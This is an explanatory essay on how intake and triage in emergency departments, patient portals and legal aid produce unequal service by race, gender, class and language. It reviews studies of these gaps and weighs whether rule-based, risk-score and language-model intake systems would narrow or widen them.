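# AI Intake Systems and Unequal Service in Medicine and Law

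## Intake, unequal service and the ways a machine could change it

Intake is the series of steps between a person's first contact with a service and the decision about what help they get. Someone hears the problem, asks questions, sorts the case and passes it on. Hospitals, clinics and law offices do this, as do legal aid programmes, which give free civil legal help to people who meet income and case-type rules. In the sorting step, called triage, staff rank people by urgency or group them by the kind of help they need.

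Patients and legal clients with similar needs often receive different service depending on race, gender, class or language, and part of that difference arises at intake. Software, from web forms to AI models that converse with applicants, now does some of the work that nurses and telephone interviewers used to do alone. Whether the software narrows or widens the gap depends a good deal on which step of intake produces the unequal treatment.

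### A patient and a tenant

A woman walks into an American emergency department with chest pain and tells a triage nurse what is wrong. The nurse asks questions, checks her vital signs and gives her a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level urgency scale on which 1 is the most urgent. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 70% of US emergency departments use the ESI.

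The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* breaks the assessment into four questions. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention. Patients who do are level 1, and any others whose presentation is high-risk are level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, a CT scan or an intravenous drug. Patients who need several are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Finally, the nurse checks for dangerous vital signs, which can prompt the nurse to move a patient up to level 2.

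Hospitals often have a fast track for chest pain as well. The urban teaching hospital in *Racial Disparities in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain* aims to perform an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) within 10 minutes of arrival, and standing orders let nurses start the ECG and the first laboratory tests before a clinician has seen the patient. The patient then waits in a monitored bed or the waiting room until a clinician takes over. How she describes her symptoms affects all of these steps. According to the editorial *Gender-Based Disparities in the Evaluation and Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes*, women with heart attacks and related conditions most commonly report breathlessness, vomiting or jaw discomfort, and staff more often attribute such symptoms to something other than the heart. A woman who mentions nausea first may therefore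 never be put on the fast track.

A tenant who calls legal aid about an eviction notice may spend hours on hold, according to *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024). Legal Services NYC's *Our Intake Process* describes a phone line that is open on weekdays from 9:30 to 4 and offers a menu of ten languages. When the average wait grows too long, the system stops putting new callers on hold, and they have to try again later. An intake specialist, who is not a lawyer, asks callers about household members, their incomes, court papers and upcoming court dates. The tenant may then receive brief advice, a referral, an appointment, or a promise of a callback within 10 business days. Some callers eventually get a lawyer to represent them.

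People seeking legal help also struggle to explain their problems. An intake worker told Attorney at Law Magazine in *On The Front Line At Legal Aid* that callers generally know they have a problem but cannot put the legal issue into words, so the interviewer has to draw out enough to assign the case. An online form gives applicants less help. Legal Aid DC has them choose a single case type from a list with separate entries for "Eviction" and "Help Getting Repairs Made", so a tenant whose landlord moved to evict her after she complained about the heating must choose between them. Intake staff may also send the case to another organisation. In Minnesota, they use a shared eligibility website to find the legal aid office most likely to take an applicant, according to LawHelpMN's *Coordinated Intake Handbook* (2024).

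Sorting mostly determines how soon the patient sees a clinician, but it can determine whether the tenant gets a lawyer at all, because Legal Services NYC, like other providers, cannot take every eligible case.

### Differences, disparities and discrimination

Suppose a hospital finds that its Hispanic patients with chest pain get less urgent ESI levels, on average, than its White patients. Age could explain this raw difference, because the White patients may be older, and older patients with chest pain are more often seriously ill. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, found this age difference in about 250,000 visits to seven emergency departments, so they repeated the comparison among patients under 50 and still found a gap in ESI levels.

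A disparity is a difference in service between groups that differences in need or preference do not explain. The National Academies' *Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report that the US Congress requested, uses a narrower definition that also excludes differences due to access, such as insurance and ability to pay. This definition suits a study of what doctors do once the patient is in the room, but it suits intake less well, because failing to get through on the telephone or to find anyone who speaks Spanish is a form of unequal service. The report counts choices as preferences only if they rest on a full and accurate understanding of the options. Preferences need careful interpretation at intake too, because a tenant who hangs up after two hours on hold may still want a lawyer.

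Discrimination is narrower than disparity. Bertrand and Duflo (2016), in *Field Experiments on Discrimination*, define it as treating a member of a minority group less favourably than a majority-group member with otherwise identical characteristics in similar circumstances. Legal definitions vary, and some depend on effects rather than intent. Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, which is treating a group worse because of a preference against it, from statistical discrimination, which is using group membership to guess at something else, such as ability to pay. Suppose two lawyers ignore the same email from a man with a Black-sounding name. One does not want Black clients, while the other has no such preference but assumes the sender cannot afford the fee. The sender gets no reply either way, and Libgober (2020), in *Getting a Lawyer While Black*, found that this happens considerably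 more often to people with Black-sounding names in at least one legal market.

Statistical discrimination depends on poor information about the individual, so an AI intake system that collects better information should reduce it, but would not reduce discrimination that comes from dislike.

*Unequal Treatment* describes the medical version. A doctor or nurse starts with an expectation about patients of a given age, class or race, and combines it with what this particular patient reports. In the simplest model,

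estimated urgency = w × (what the patient reports) + (1 − w) × (what the nurse expects of the group),

where w runs from 0 to 1 and rises with how well the nurse understands the patient. Some invented numbers show the effect. Two patients both describe symptoms worth 8 on a ten-point scale, and the nurse expects an average of 6 from one group and 4 from the other. If she understands both patients well (w = 0.9), her estimates are 7.8 and 7.6. If she struggles to follow either of them (w = 0.5), the estimates are 7 and 6, a gap five times as large, with no ill will anywhere. Bertrand and Duflo add a complication: prejudice can itself be the reason why someone never gathers the information. An interviewer who feels distant from a caller may ask fewer follow-up questions and then fall back on the stereotype.

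Unequal service is hard to identify from data alone. Researchers rarely see everything the nurse or lawyer saw, so a gap that remains after statistical adjustment may reflect something missing from the data. Bertrand and Duflo point out that adjustment can also hide discrimination when the variables adjusted for are themselves products of it. For example, patients whom doctors have long dismissed will have fewer diagnoses on file, so adjusting for recorded illness makes them look healthier than they are.

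Gaps between institutions need to be separated from gaps inside them. Steenhuis and Westermann wrote 16 tenant problems and worked out how three Missouri legal aid programmes should respond to each under their own written rules. Two programmes should each accept eight at first contact and the third should accept two, though labelling mistakes may have made that last count slightly low. Hospitals also vary. Among 21 Californian emergency departments, Sax and colleagues found a threefold spread in how often staff rated patients as less urgent than they were. If one group lives mostly near the stricter office or the less accurate hospital, a regional disparity appears even if each institution treats everyone it serves alike, and an intake system in a single office cannot close it.

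### Errors of sorting, and a false repair

Undertriage means giving a case a lower urgency than it needed, and overtriage a higher one. The harm from undertriage depends on what other procedures are in place. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, followed nearly 6,000 patients with one of three emergencies. Among those with a tear in the wall of the aorta, undertriaged patients waited about 18 minutes longer for an order for a key drug and 64 minutes longer for transfer or admission. Among those with the most recognisable type of heart attack, undertriage changed the time to an ECG order by less than a minute, apparently because nurses in these hospitals ordered a rapid ECG for such patients whatever their triage level. Overtriage does harm indirectly, by using up a bed or a clinician's time that a sicker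 patient needed. Both errors also occur in legal intake. An office undertriages a case, for example, when it files an eviction hearing due next week under general housing questions.

A hospital or law office that finds a disparity can also fix it badly by levelling down, which means closing the gap by serving the better-served group worse instead of serving the other group better. Suppose a triage system catches 90 of every 100 heart attacks in men and 75 of every 100 in women. A revised system that catches 75 in both groups closes the gap, but it misses 15 more heart attacks per 100 in men and catches no more in women.

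Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace the problem to measurement. Many fairness methods score a model only on the difference between groups, which can be reduced by making performance worse for the better-served group. They object to such losses when no one else benefits. The objection doesn't apply to a legal aid office that gives ten of its 100 places to a neglected group with equally urgent cases, because that group gains the places the other loses. They propose minimum rates instead, such as requiring the system to catch at least 90% of heart attacks in every group.

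### Four kinds of intake system

A fixed questionnaire asks set questions and applies human-written rules to the answers to produce a yes, a no or the next question. LegalServer, case-management software that Minnesota's coordinated programmes and others use, works this way at the eligibility stage. According to LegalServer's *Eligibility Screen*, staff see a green check or an orange arrow beside each criterion, with an explanation of any failure. They can override the result on one set of funding rules if they give a reason, and then accept the case, reject it or leave it pending.

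A risk score trained on records uses data such as age, vital signs, past visits and diagnoses to produce a number, often the estimated probability of some event. Its makers choose that event, but the records often don't include the thing they care about. In that case they train the model on a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) describes a widely used algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so the algorithm rated Black patients no higher than White patients who were less sick.

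The third kind is a conversational system built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text. It takes in the person's own words and written instructions from the hospital or law office, and can produce a follow-up question, a summary for staff, or a category or urgency level. It needs no local records to start because it has already learned from its pretraining data, a very large body of text.

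Hybrid systems combine hand-written rules with an LLM. The one that Steenhuis and Westermann piloted for Missouri tenants runs on a phone and takes about five minutes. The rules check location and the statutory requirements. The tenant then describes the problem in her own words, and the LLM receives this description and the full text of the local programme's intake rules. It can only respond that she qualifies, respond that she does not, or ask a further question, up to ten times. The tenant sees a hedged answer, a warning that the tool can be wrong, and the number to call for a full intake.

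The two researchers tested eight models on their 16 problems under three sets of rules, which gave 384 answers. The models asked a needless follow-up question 83 times, wrongly accepted a case 49 times and wrongly turned one away three times. Their main instruction was to avoid turning away people who qualified. These 2024 models are well behind current ones, but the pattern of errors reflects a choice that designers with other priorities could have made differently.

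### The hopeful argument

The argument that AI intake will narrow the gap has three premises, and it needs all of them.

1. *Much of the gap comes from human discretion at intake.* Joseph and colleagues note that the ESI contains few objective criteria and leaves nurses considerable latitude. Bertrand and Duflo, reviewing the psychology, report that unconscious bias is likeliest to drive behaviour when a case is ambiguous, time is short and the mind is overloaded. A crowded triage desk supplies all of those conditions.

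2. *A machine asks everyone the same questions.* It does not cut a caller short at the end of a long shift or skip the follow-up because an accent is hard to understand. Sax and colleagues concluded from their study of mistriage that more standardised, data-driven triage might promote more equitable care.

3. *Staff act on the output.* A correct urgency level helps the patient only if it changes who sees her and when.

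If the premises hold, a uniform procedure replaces the discretionary one, and whatever part of the gap arose from discretion shrinks.

### The worried argument

The opposing argument has four premises.

1. *Models learn from records and text of unequal treatment.* The cost-based risk score is the standard example. KFF cites another from the very start of intake: a scheduling model drew on employment, postcode, insurance type and past missed appointments, and Black patients ended up waiting 33% longer than others.

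2. *Identity shows through wording even when nobody states it.* Removing the name and the race field from a case leaves the person's own sentences. KFF reports that several AI models recommended inferior treatment for Black mental health patients even when the case only implied their race.

3. *The people who get the worst service use such systems least, or tell them least.* *Unequal Treatment* cites a survey in which as many as one in five Spanish-speaking Latinos had not sought medical care because of language barriers. Libgober observes that some people looking for a lawyer give up after a very limited search, and that word of failed searches spreads and discourages others from starting.

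4. *One flawed system repeats its error everywhere.* A prejudiced nurse affects the patients on her own shifts. A fault in software reaches every patient in every hospital that installs it.

These premises can be true or false independently. Any of the first three could widen the gap by itself, and the fourth multiplies any existing error. They are also compatible with the hopeful premises. Nurses' discretion may well produce much of the gap, and a model trained on those nurses' decisions may well reproduce it. The net effect would then depend on how much of the gap the machine removes and how much it copies.

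## Measuring unequal service when patients seek care

To tell whether an intake system narrows the gap in service between patients, a hospital must know how large the gap was beforehand and how much of it arose at intake. Most of the evidence on both points comes from hospital records. These cover hundreds of thousands of real visits but contain only part of what the nurse or doctor saw. Experiments with invented patients control what staff see, but the samples are small and the staff's answers don't affect anyone's care.

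### Pain relief and race

Pain is useful for studying unequal service because patients score it themselves, usually from 0 to 10, which gives researchers a rough measure of need. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) describes an older study of emergency patients with broken limbs. White patients received pain relief in 74% of cases and Black patients in 57%, although the two groups reported similar pain.

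That gap looks larger or smaller depending on how it is reported. Black patients were 23% less likely than White patients to get pain relief (57% versus 74%, a ratio of 0.77). Medical researchers more often report an odds ratio, which compares the odds for each group, meaning the number of people who got something divided by the number who did not. The odds were 74 to 26, or 2.85, for White patients and 57 to 43, or 1.33, for Black patients, which gives an odds ratio of 0.47. Reading that as "53% less likely" more than doubles the gap. This error is small for rare outcomes and large for common ones such as pain relief.

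In *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States*, Hirani, Benkli and colleagues pooled 11 studies published since 2011 with an earlier meta-analysis. The odds of receiving an opioid were 0.83 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.73 to 0.94. For Hispanic patients the ratio was 0.80. If 40% of White patients at a hospital got an opioid, a ratio of 0.83 would mean about 36% of Black patients did. The ratios for receiving any pain relief were 0.87 for Black patients and 0.88 for Hispanic patients, but both intervals included 1, so it is unclear whether that gap exists. Results also varied considerably across the 15 groups of patients studied. Black patients were less likely to get opioids in seven groups, more likely in one, and neither in the other seven.

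*Racial and ethnic disparities in the management of acute pain* covers only emergency departments. In a news report on it, Lisa Rapaport wrote that across 14 studies, Black patients were 40% less likely than White patients to receive medication, and Hispanic patients were 25% less likely. Those percentages are probably reworded odds ratios. If so, the difference in patients' chances of receiving medication was smaller than the percentages suggest.

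Much of the gap in pain treatment seems to be in which drug patients get. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Limb Fractures* compared 8,347 children with a broken limb at one Boston hospital and adjusted for their pain scores. The odds of getting an opioid were 0.61 times as high for Black children and 0.66 times as high for Hispanic children as for White children, yet both groups were more likely to get some kind of pain relief. Adults show a similar pattern. Researchers writing for Medical Xpress (2023) examined more than 200,000 emergency visits for pain between 1999 and 2020 and found that Black patients were 25% more likely to receive only non-opioid drugs such as ibuprofen. The type and severity of pain did not differ significantly by race, and gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for insurance, age and region.

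A gap in treatment between groups doesn't show which group got the wrong treatment. American doctors have overprescribed opioids, so some White patients may have received opioids they should not have had. Comparing each group's care with an outside standard can show how far it falls short. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of patients with advanced cancer in which 50% of non-minority patients received the prescription that World Health Organization guidelines called for, compared with 35% of minority patients.

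These studies also give little evidence of where in the visit the gap arises. A doctor may recognise a patient's pain and decide not to treat it, or may never recognise it. Only the failure to recognise pain is a problem of hearing and sorting. In one study that Hoffman and colleagues review, physicians rated pain lower than the patient did for 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from failures to recognise pain.

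### False beliefs about the body

Hoffman and colleagues ran an experiment on why this might happen. They asked 222 White medical students and residents (doctors in training) to read two short cases, one about a Black patient and one about a White patient, rate each patient's pain, and recommend treatment. The participants also judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of them false. About half marked at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty percent of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted the most common false statement, that Black people have thicker skin.

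Participants who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's on the 0-to-10 scale, and their treatment recommendations for the Black patient were less accurate. Those who accepted few of the statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and recommended treatment equally accurately for both patients. Across the whole sample, race had no significant effect on pain ratings. A hospital that compared only the average ratings for Black and White patients would therefore miss that some of its staff were underestimating Black patients' pain.

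The researchers could vary the patient's race but could not assign beliefs, so the people who accepted false statements may have differed in other ways, such as how much medicine they knew. Still, the result fits earlier research in which racial attitudes mostly did not predict bias about pain. It looks more like what economists call statistical discrimination, here based on a false belief, than like dislike.

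*Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that both White and Black Americans, including nurses, assume that Black people feel less pain. Two further experiments traced this assumption to perceived status, as people seem to think that hardship toughens the body. If so, the assumption may not be only about race, and poor White patients could face the same error.

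### Women's pain

The best evidence on gender comes from *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024), which combines 21,851 discharge notes from emergency departments in two countries with an experiment. Male and female doctors both prescribed pain relief to women less often than to men, even after the researchers adjusted for the pain score and many features of the patient, the physician and the department. The researchers then gave written cases to 109 nurses, who judged women's pain to be less intense than men's. The experiment makes it harder to attribute the prescribing gap to unrecorded differences between male and female patients.

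Nurses in that study were also 10% less likely to record a pain score for women than for men. A hospital that audits only visits with a recorded score will therefore leave out proportionally more women, possibly including those whose pain the staff took least seriously.

The gaps are moderate. *The Importance of Gender-Sensitive Health Care* describes a study of 981 emergency patients with abdominal pain, in which 60% of women and 67% of men with comparable scores got adequate medication. In *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, women waited a median of 16 minutes longer for their first dose. Their triage categories, pain scores and final diagnoses differed little from men's, so most of that delay probably arose after triage, where a better intake system would not reduce it.

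Other studies help identify which decisions produce the inequality. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* covers 106,888 helicopter rescue missions. The inequality lay mainly in whether crews started pain relief and whether they moved to stronger drugs. Once crews started treatment, women's pain fell about as much as men's. *Unequal Relief*, on patients with heart attacks and related conditions, found inequality at two stages. Triage staff were less likely to rate women as highly urgent, and women then received morphine less often than men with the same urgency rating. But women and men were about equally likely to receive fentanyl, another strong opioid, so some of the second gap may reflect a choice between drugs rather than a failure to treat.

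### Triage levels and later work-ups

Joseph and colleagues studied intake, which comes before pain relief, using visits between 2019 and early 2023 by adults with chest pain, shortness of breath, abdominal pain, nausea or vomiting, or a fall. White patients got more urgent ESI levels than Hispanic patients for all five complaints, and more urgent levels than Black patients for all except shortness of breath.

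The researchers also measured how much work the physicians then did, using work relative value units, a billing measure that rises with the effort and complexity of an evaluation and with any tests and procedures. The results for chest pain follow.

| Average for chest pain visits | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI level (higher is less urgent) | 2.55 | 2.62 | 2.68 |
| ESI level, patients under 50 | 2.66 | 2.72 | 2.76 |
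| Physician work units | 3.55 | 4.32 | 4.13 |
| Physician work units, ESI level 3 only | 3.04 | 3.90 | 3.77 |

A difference of 0.13 in average ESI level would result if nurses rated 13 of every 100 Hispanic patients one level less urgent than similar White patients. Such differences look small because nurses put nearly everyone at level 2 or 3, but patients at level 2 get priority for the next available bed, while those at level 3 can wait for hours on a crowded day.

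Physicians did more work for Black and Hispanic patients, which is evidence against the possibility that their levels reflected milder chest pain. Among patients at level 3, whom the nurses had judged to be about equally urgent, Black patients received 28% more physician work than White patients. This suggests that some of these Black patients belonged at level 2.

That inference treats physician work as a measure of need, but work can rise for other reasons. A nurse who cannot understand a patient may miss an alarming detail and assign a less urgent level. The physician, facing the same language barrier, may order extra tests to compensate for a poor history. Less urgent levels and more physician work would then appear together even among patients who were no sicker than average. Patients whose main language was not English had slightly less urgent levels for chest pain (2.62 against 2.59)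 and much more physician work (4.38 units against 3.70). Language could explain much of the result for Hispanic patients, since only about half of them had English as their main language. It explains little of the result for Black patients, because 89% of them had English as their main language.

An unfamiliar medical history might have the same effect, but the data support that idea less. Among patients with chest pain, those without a primary care doctor in the hospital network got slightly less physician work than those with one.

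Bias among physicians could also make the mistriage look less severe than it was. Earlier studies found that doctors order fewer CT scans for Black and Hispanic patients. If that happened here, physician work understates those patients' needs.

White patients were older, which explains some of the gap in levels. Their median age was 56, compared with 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients. Among people under 50, the gap between White and Hispanic patients shrinks from 0.13 to 0.10 for chest pain and from 0.23 to 0.11 for falls. The researchers compared averages within such groups and did not adjust for several factors at once, so a combination of smaller differences could explain more of the gap. The work-up result also needs repeating elsewhere, because earlier research had found more intensive visits among White patients.

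Adjustment can also remove too much. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* (Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues, 2025) covers 93,728 visits to one Boston emergency department. The median wait for a physician was 31 minutes for Black patients and 24 for White patients. After adjustment for age, sex and ESI level, the difference was 3.2 minutes. But if nurses rated some Black patients as less urgent than they were, adjusting for ESI level removes the extra wait that the error caused. The 3.2 minutes may therefore understate the unequal treatment, though the unadjusted 7 minutes may overstate it. The study also found a wider gap in alerts that staff can call on their own judgement than in alerts with stricter criteria, which is relevant to how much discretion an intake system should leave to staff.

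### The same case with three actors

Researchers who study records cannot fully separate a nurse's reaction to a patient's race from her reaction to something correlated with race. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. Researchers filmed four triage cases in three versions each, with a White, a Black or a Hispanic actor, and randomly assigned nurses to see one version of each case. They took the correct triage level for each case from the ESI handbook, so they did not have to infer it from later treatment. They invited 805 nurses from five emergency departments, and 191 responded, giving 721 ratings in total.

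The nurses undertriaged 24% of the Hispanic actors' cases, 22% of the Black actors' and 18% of the White actors'. These raw differences were not statistically significant. If nurses treated all three groups alike, chance would produce differences at least this large about half the time (p = 0.48).

The researchers then adjusted for the actor's sex and for differences between cases, nurses and hospitals. The odds of undertriage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic actors as for White actors (interval 1.002 to 2.82), a barely significant difference. For Black actors, the odds were 1.53 times as high as for White actors (interval 0.91 to 2.56), which was not significant. Nurses thought 37% of Hispanic patients were very likely to need admission, compared with 48% of Black patients and 49% of White patients, a significant difference. Their choices of where to send the patient next, such as a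 room or the waiting room, did not differ significantly.

The result for Black actors was not statistically significant, but that does not show equal treatment. Each group had only about 240 viewings, and the interval runs from slightly lower odds of undertriage to odds two and a half times as high. A similar test on a smaller hospital staff would be even less able to rule out a gap.

Randomisation removes differences between patients, but nurses may still have responded to differences in acting, such as one actor seeming calmer than another in the same case. Only 24% of the invited nurses took part, and they watched a video without the pressure of a crowded waiting room. If haste and overload make bias worse, the experiment will understate it. The results support the view that bias contributes to the gap in the records, at least for Hispanic patients, but the experiment is too small to show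 how much.

### Equal rates and unequal odds

A hospital that compares only how often its nurses undertriage each group can miss disparities that appear after adjustment. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,564 visits to 15 emergency departments by children with mental health or behavioural symptoms. Nurses undertriaged 8.1% of Hispanic children, 8.3% of Black children and 8.5% of White children. After adjustment, however, the odds of undertriage were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children as for White children, and 1.28 times as high for Black children.

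The gap in undertriage appears only when the researchers hold other factors constant, including the child's age, sex and language, the time of arrival, earlier visits and the hospital. Nurses undertriaged 849 Hispanic children and correctly triaged 3,502, for odds of 0.242. The odds for White children were also 0.242 (2,997 to 12,396), so the odds ratio before adjustment is 1.00. For Black children it is 1.02. These ratios, like the adjusted ones, compare undertriage only with correct triage and leave out the 57% of visits that nurses overtriaged, so that exclusion does not explain the gap.

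Which hospital a child goes to probably contributes, since accuracy varied between sites. As a hypothetical example, suppose a careful hospital undertriages 4% of White children and 6% of Hispanic children, and a careless one undertriages 10% and 14%. Hispanic children do worse at both. But if 70% of Hispanic children and only 20% of White children go to the careful hospital, the overall rates are 8.4% for Hispanic children and 8.8% for White children.

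Across the 15 departments, Hispanic and Black children were not undertriaged more often than White children, but they apparently were when compared with otherwise similar children in the same department. This adjusted comparison is more relevant to a single hospital buying an intake system. It also deserves more suspicion than a gap that is visible before adjustment, because it depends on which factors the researchers put into the model. Children whose families preferred Spanish were undertriaged more often than those whose families preferred English, both before adjustment (10.4% against 8.3%) and after it (odds ratio 1.31).

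The definition of undertriage matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues inferred it from vital signs, pain scores, emergency drugs and the resources that staff used, so biased treatment could distort the standard. *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine* (Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain, 2025) used a stricter definition at a single children's trauma centre, counting only children at ESI level 4 or 5 who were later admitted or needed oxygen, intravenous drugs or nebulised drugs. White children there had about twice the odds of undertriage that Black children had, the reverse of the usual finding. Hispanic children and Spanish-speaking families again had higher odds. The pattern for Spanish speakers recurs in these studies, but even the direction of the racial gap can change from place to place, so a hospital cannot assume that published gaps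 match its own.

### Messages to the doctor

Patients who already have a doctor often first raise a new problem through a patient portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. In most of the practices that Mitchell Tang and colleagues studied, a nurse or medical assistant reads the message first and decides whether to answer it or pass it on, though many patients assume that the doctor reads it. Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages* (2026) reports the study's results, which cover 3,619,390 messages that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, from 2021 to 2023.

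Someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of messages, but the clinician the patient wrote to replied to only 32.0%. The racial gap was mostly in who replied. Black patients were 1.1 percentage points less likely than White patients to get any reply and 3.7 points less likely to get one from the intended clinician, a relative drop of 11.6%. These figures are adjusted for the patient's clinical characteristics, the time of sending, and the practice and clinician who received the message. The intended clinician also replied less often to Hispanic patients, patients who preferred a language other than English, those whose education ended at high school, and those on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes). According to Becker's Hospital Review, an earlier study at Boston Medical Center similarly found that minority patients were equally likely to get a reply, but got fewer from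 attending physicians and more from nurses.

Tang and colleagues then asked whether the gap came from what patients asked for or from how they wrote. For a random subsample of about 990,000 messages in English, they used software to sort the content into 20 topics and to measure style: length, reading level, sentiment, punctuation, polite words and the opening line. As epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026) explains, they divided each gap between content and style with a statistical decomposition. In general, such a method works like this:

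contribution of a feature = (difference in how often the two groups use it) × (its effect on the chance of a reply).

Suppose 40% of one group's messages and 30% of another's lack a greeting, and lacking one lowers the chance of a reply by 8 percentage points. The difference in greetings then contributes 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 percentage points to the gap in reply rates. Adding the contributions of all the style features gives the total contribution of style.

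| Gap in replies from the intended clinician | Explained by style | Explained by content | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 48.0% | 5.7% | 46.3% |
| Hispanic and White patients | 34.9% | below zero | over 65% |
| High school only and college degree | 60.5% | 12.7% | 26.8% |
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 42.8% | 10.1% | 47.1% |

For Black patients, style accounts for about 1.8 of the 3.7 points (3.7 × 0.48) and content for about 0.2, which leaves about 1.7 that neither explains. These point figures are approximate because the gap comes from the full sample and the shares from the subsample. The negative share for Hispanic patients means that, based only on the topics they wrote about, they would be expected to get slightly more replies than White patients.

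Some effects of style were large. Clinicians personally answered 38.7% of messages addressed to them that opened with their last name, and 25.7% of those with no greeting. They answered 49.7% of messages of 200 words or more, and 21.0% of those of 25 words or fewer. Messages with question marks or exclamation marks were also answered more often. Messages containing "please" were answered less often, perhaps because people use the word in routine requests.

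If staff are reacting to style, hiding the patient's name and race from them would not remove this part of the gap. A language model that sorts messages might also react to style, and a hospital would have to test for that separately.

The study doesn't prove that style causes the difference, because style may partly reflect need. Someone with frightening symptoms may write a longer message, and the study's 20 topics are too coarse to separate a slightly raised blood pressure reading from a dangerous one. A greeting is less likely to reflect illness, but staff may read "Dear Dr. Tang" as a request for Dr. Tang in particular, and a difference in patients' preferences is not a disparity. The researchers think these explanations are less likely because the pattern held across topics and groups of patients. Giving triage staff the same request written in two styles would be a more direct test.

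The findings also have narrower limits. The records leave out replies by telephone or in person. The subsample excludes the 1% of messages not written in English, so the shares describe only people who wrote to their doctor in English. A reply from a nurse may be quicker and just as good, so not hearing from the intended clinician does not always harm the patient.

### Slow practices and unequal ones

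Tang and colleagues compared patients who wrote to the same practice. In *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025) also measured how much of the overall gap comes from some groups using slower practices. They used about 1.27 million message threads from 2021 in the same hospital system and checked whether anyone on the care team replied within one business day. The table gives each group's shortfall in percentage points, first unadjusted, then adjusted for the patient's characteristics, postcode and time of sending, and finally comparing patients only with others at the same clinic.

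| Shortfall in replies within one business day | Plain difference | After adjustment | Within the same clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with White | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Hispanic, compared with White | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Medicaid, compared with commercial insurance | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Medicare and Medicaid together, compared with commercial insurance | 9.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Preferring Spanish, compared with English | 10.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

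Slow clinics contribute most to the gaps for Hispanic patients and Spanish speakers. Comparing patients within the same clinic narrows the Hispanic gap by 1.3 points and the Spanish one by 1.6, but the Black one by only 0.2. The sensible remedy for that part of the gaps is more staff or better procedures at the slow clinics, including people who can answer in Spanish. A change in triage could reduce the gaps that remain within clinics, which are small for race and larger for language and insurance. Because the adjusted model includes all these characteristics together, the Hispanic row excludes most of any penalty for preferring Spanish, which appears in its own row.

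Adjusting for message topic barely changed these results, consistent with Tang and colleagues' findings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because the two studies share a hospital system, several researchers and part of their study period.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Within the same clinic, Hispanic patients were slightly less likely than White patients to get a reply within a business day, but the replies they did get came about an hour sooner on average. Response times alone would suggest that Hispanic patients received better service.

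These figures cover only people who sent a message. Among patients who saw a primary care clinician in 2021, 44% of those who preferred English sent at least one message, compared with 17% of those who preferred Spanish.

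## Measuring unequal service when clients seek a lawyer

Hospitals record every patient their nurses triage, but private lawyers usually keep no record of the people whose emails they ignore. To find out whom these lawyers turn away, researchers have emailed them while posing as prospective clients. These experiments test the lawyers' first reply. Evidence about social class comes mostly from legal aid, where staff turn people away under written rules, and evidence about the quality of lawyers' work comes largely from criminal courts.

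### How an email audit works

In an email audit, researchers send many lawyers the same request for help, vary the client's name to suggest a different race, ethnicity or gender, and count the replies. They assign the names at random, so a difference in reply rates too large to be chance must come from the names. Unlike the nurses who rated filmed patients, the lawyers believe the client is real and are deciding how to spend their own time.

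An audit measures only part of any gap because it leaves out differences in how real clients write. Every sender in an audit writes equally well, and the lawyers who checked Libgober's draft warned him that it might be conspicuously better than most real requests. Differences in writing style accounted for about half of the gap between Black and White patients in replies from their own doctors. An audit can also confuse the effects of race with those of class, because distinctively Black names are more common among people born in poorer areas to parents with less education.

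### Opposite results in two states

Libgober first emailed 96 lawyers whom California certifies as specialists in criminal law, posing as a 34-year-old medical sales representative who had refused a breath test, lost their driving licence and wanted it back. Each email mentioned an income of about $40,000 or $80,000 and used the name Darnell Jackson, Latoya Jackson, Brad McCarthy or Laurie McCarthy. The lawyers replied to 19% of the Black-named emails and 40% of the White-named ones. If names made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 26.

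The replies also differed in quality, at least in the examples Libgober prints. One lawyer explained California's law on breath tests to Brad, went through his options and gave him a mobile number. Darnell got one reply that asked who had referred him and another that warned him in capital letters that he had only ten days to challenge the suspension. Libgober picked these few emails himself and did not score the quality of the rest.

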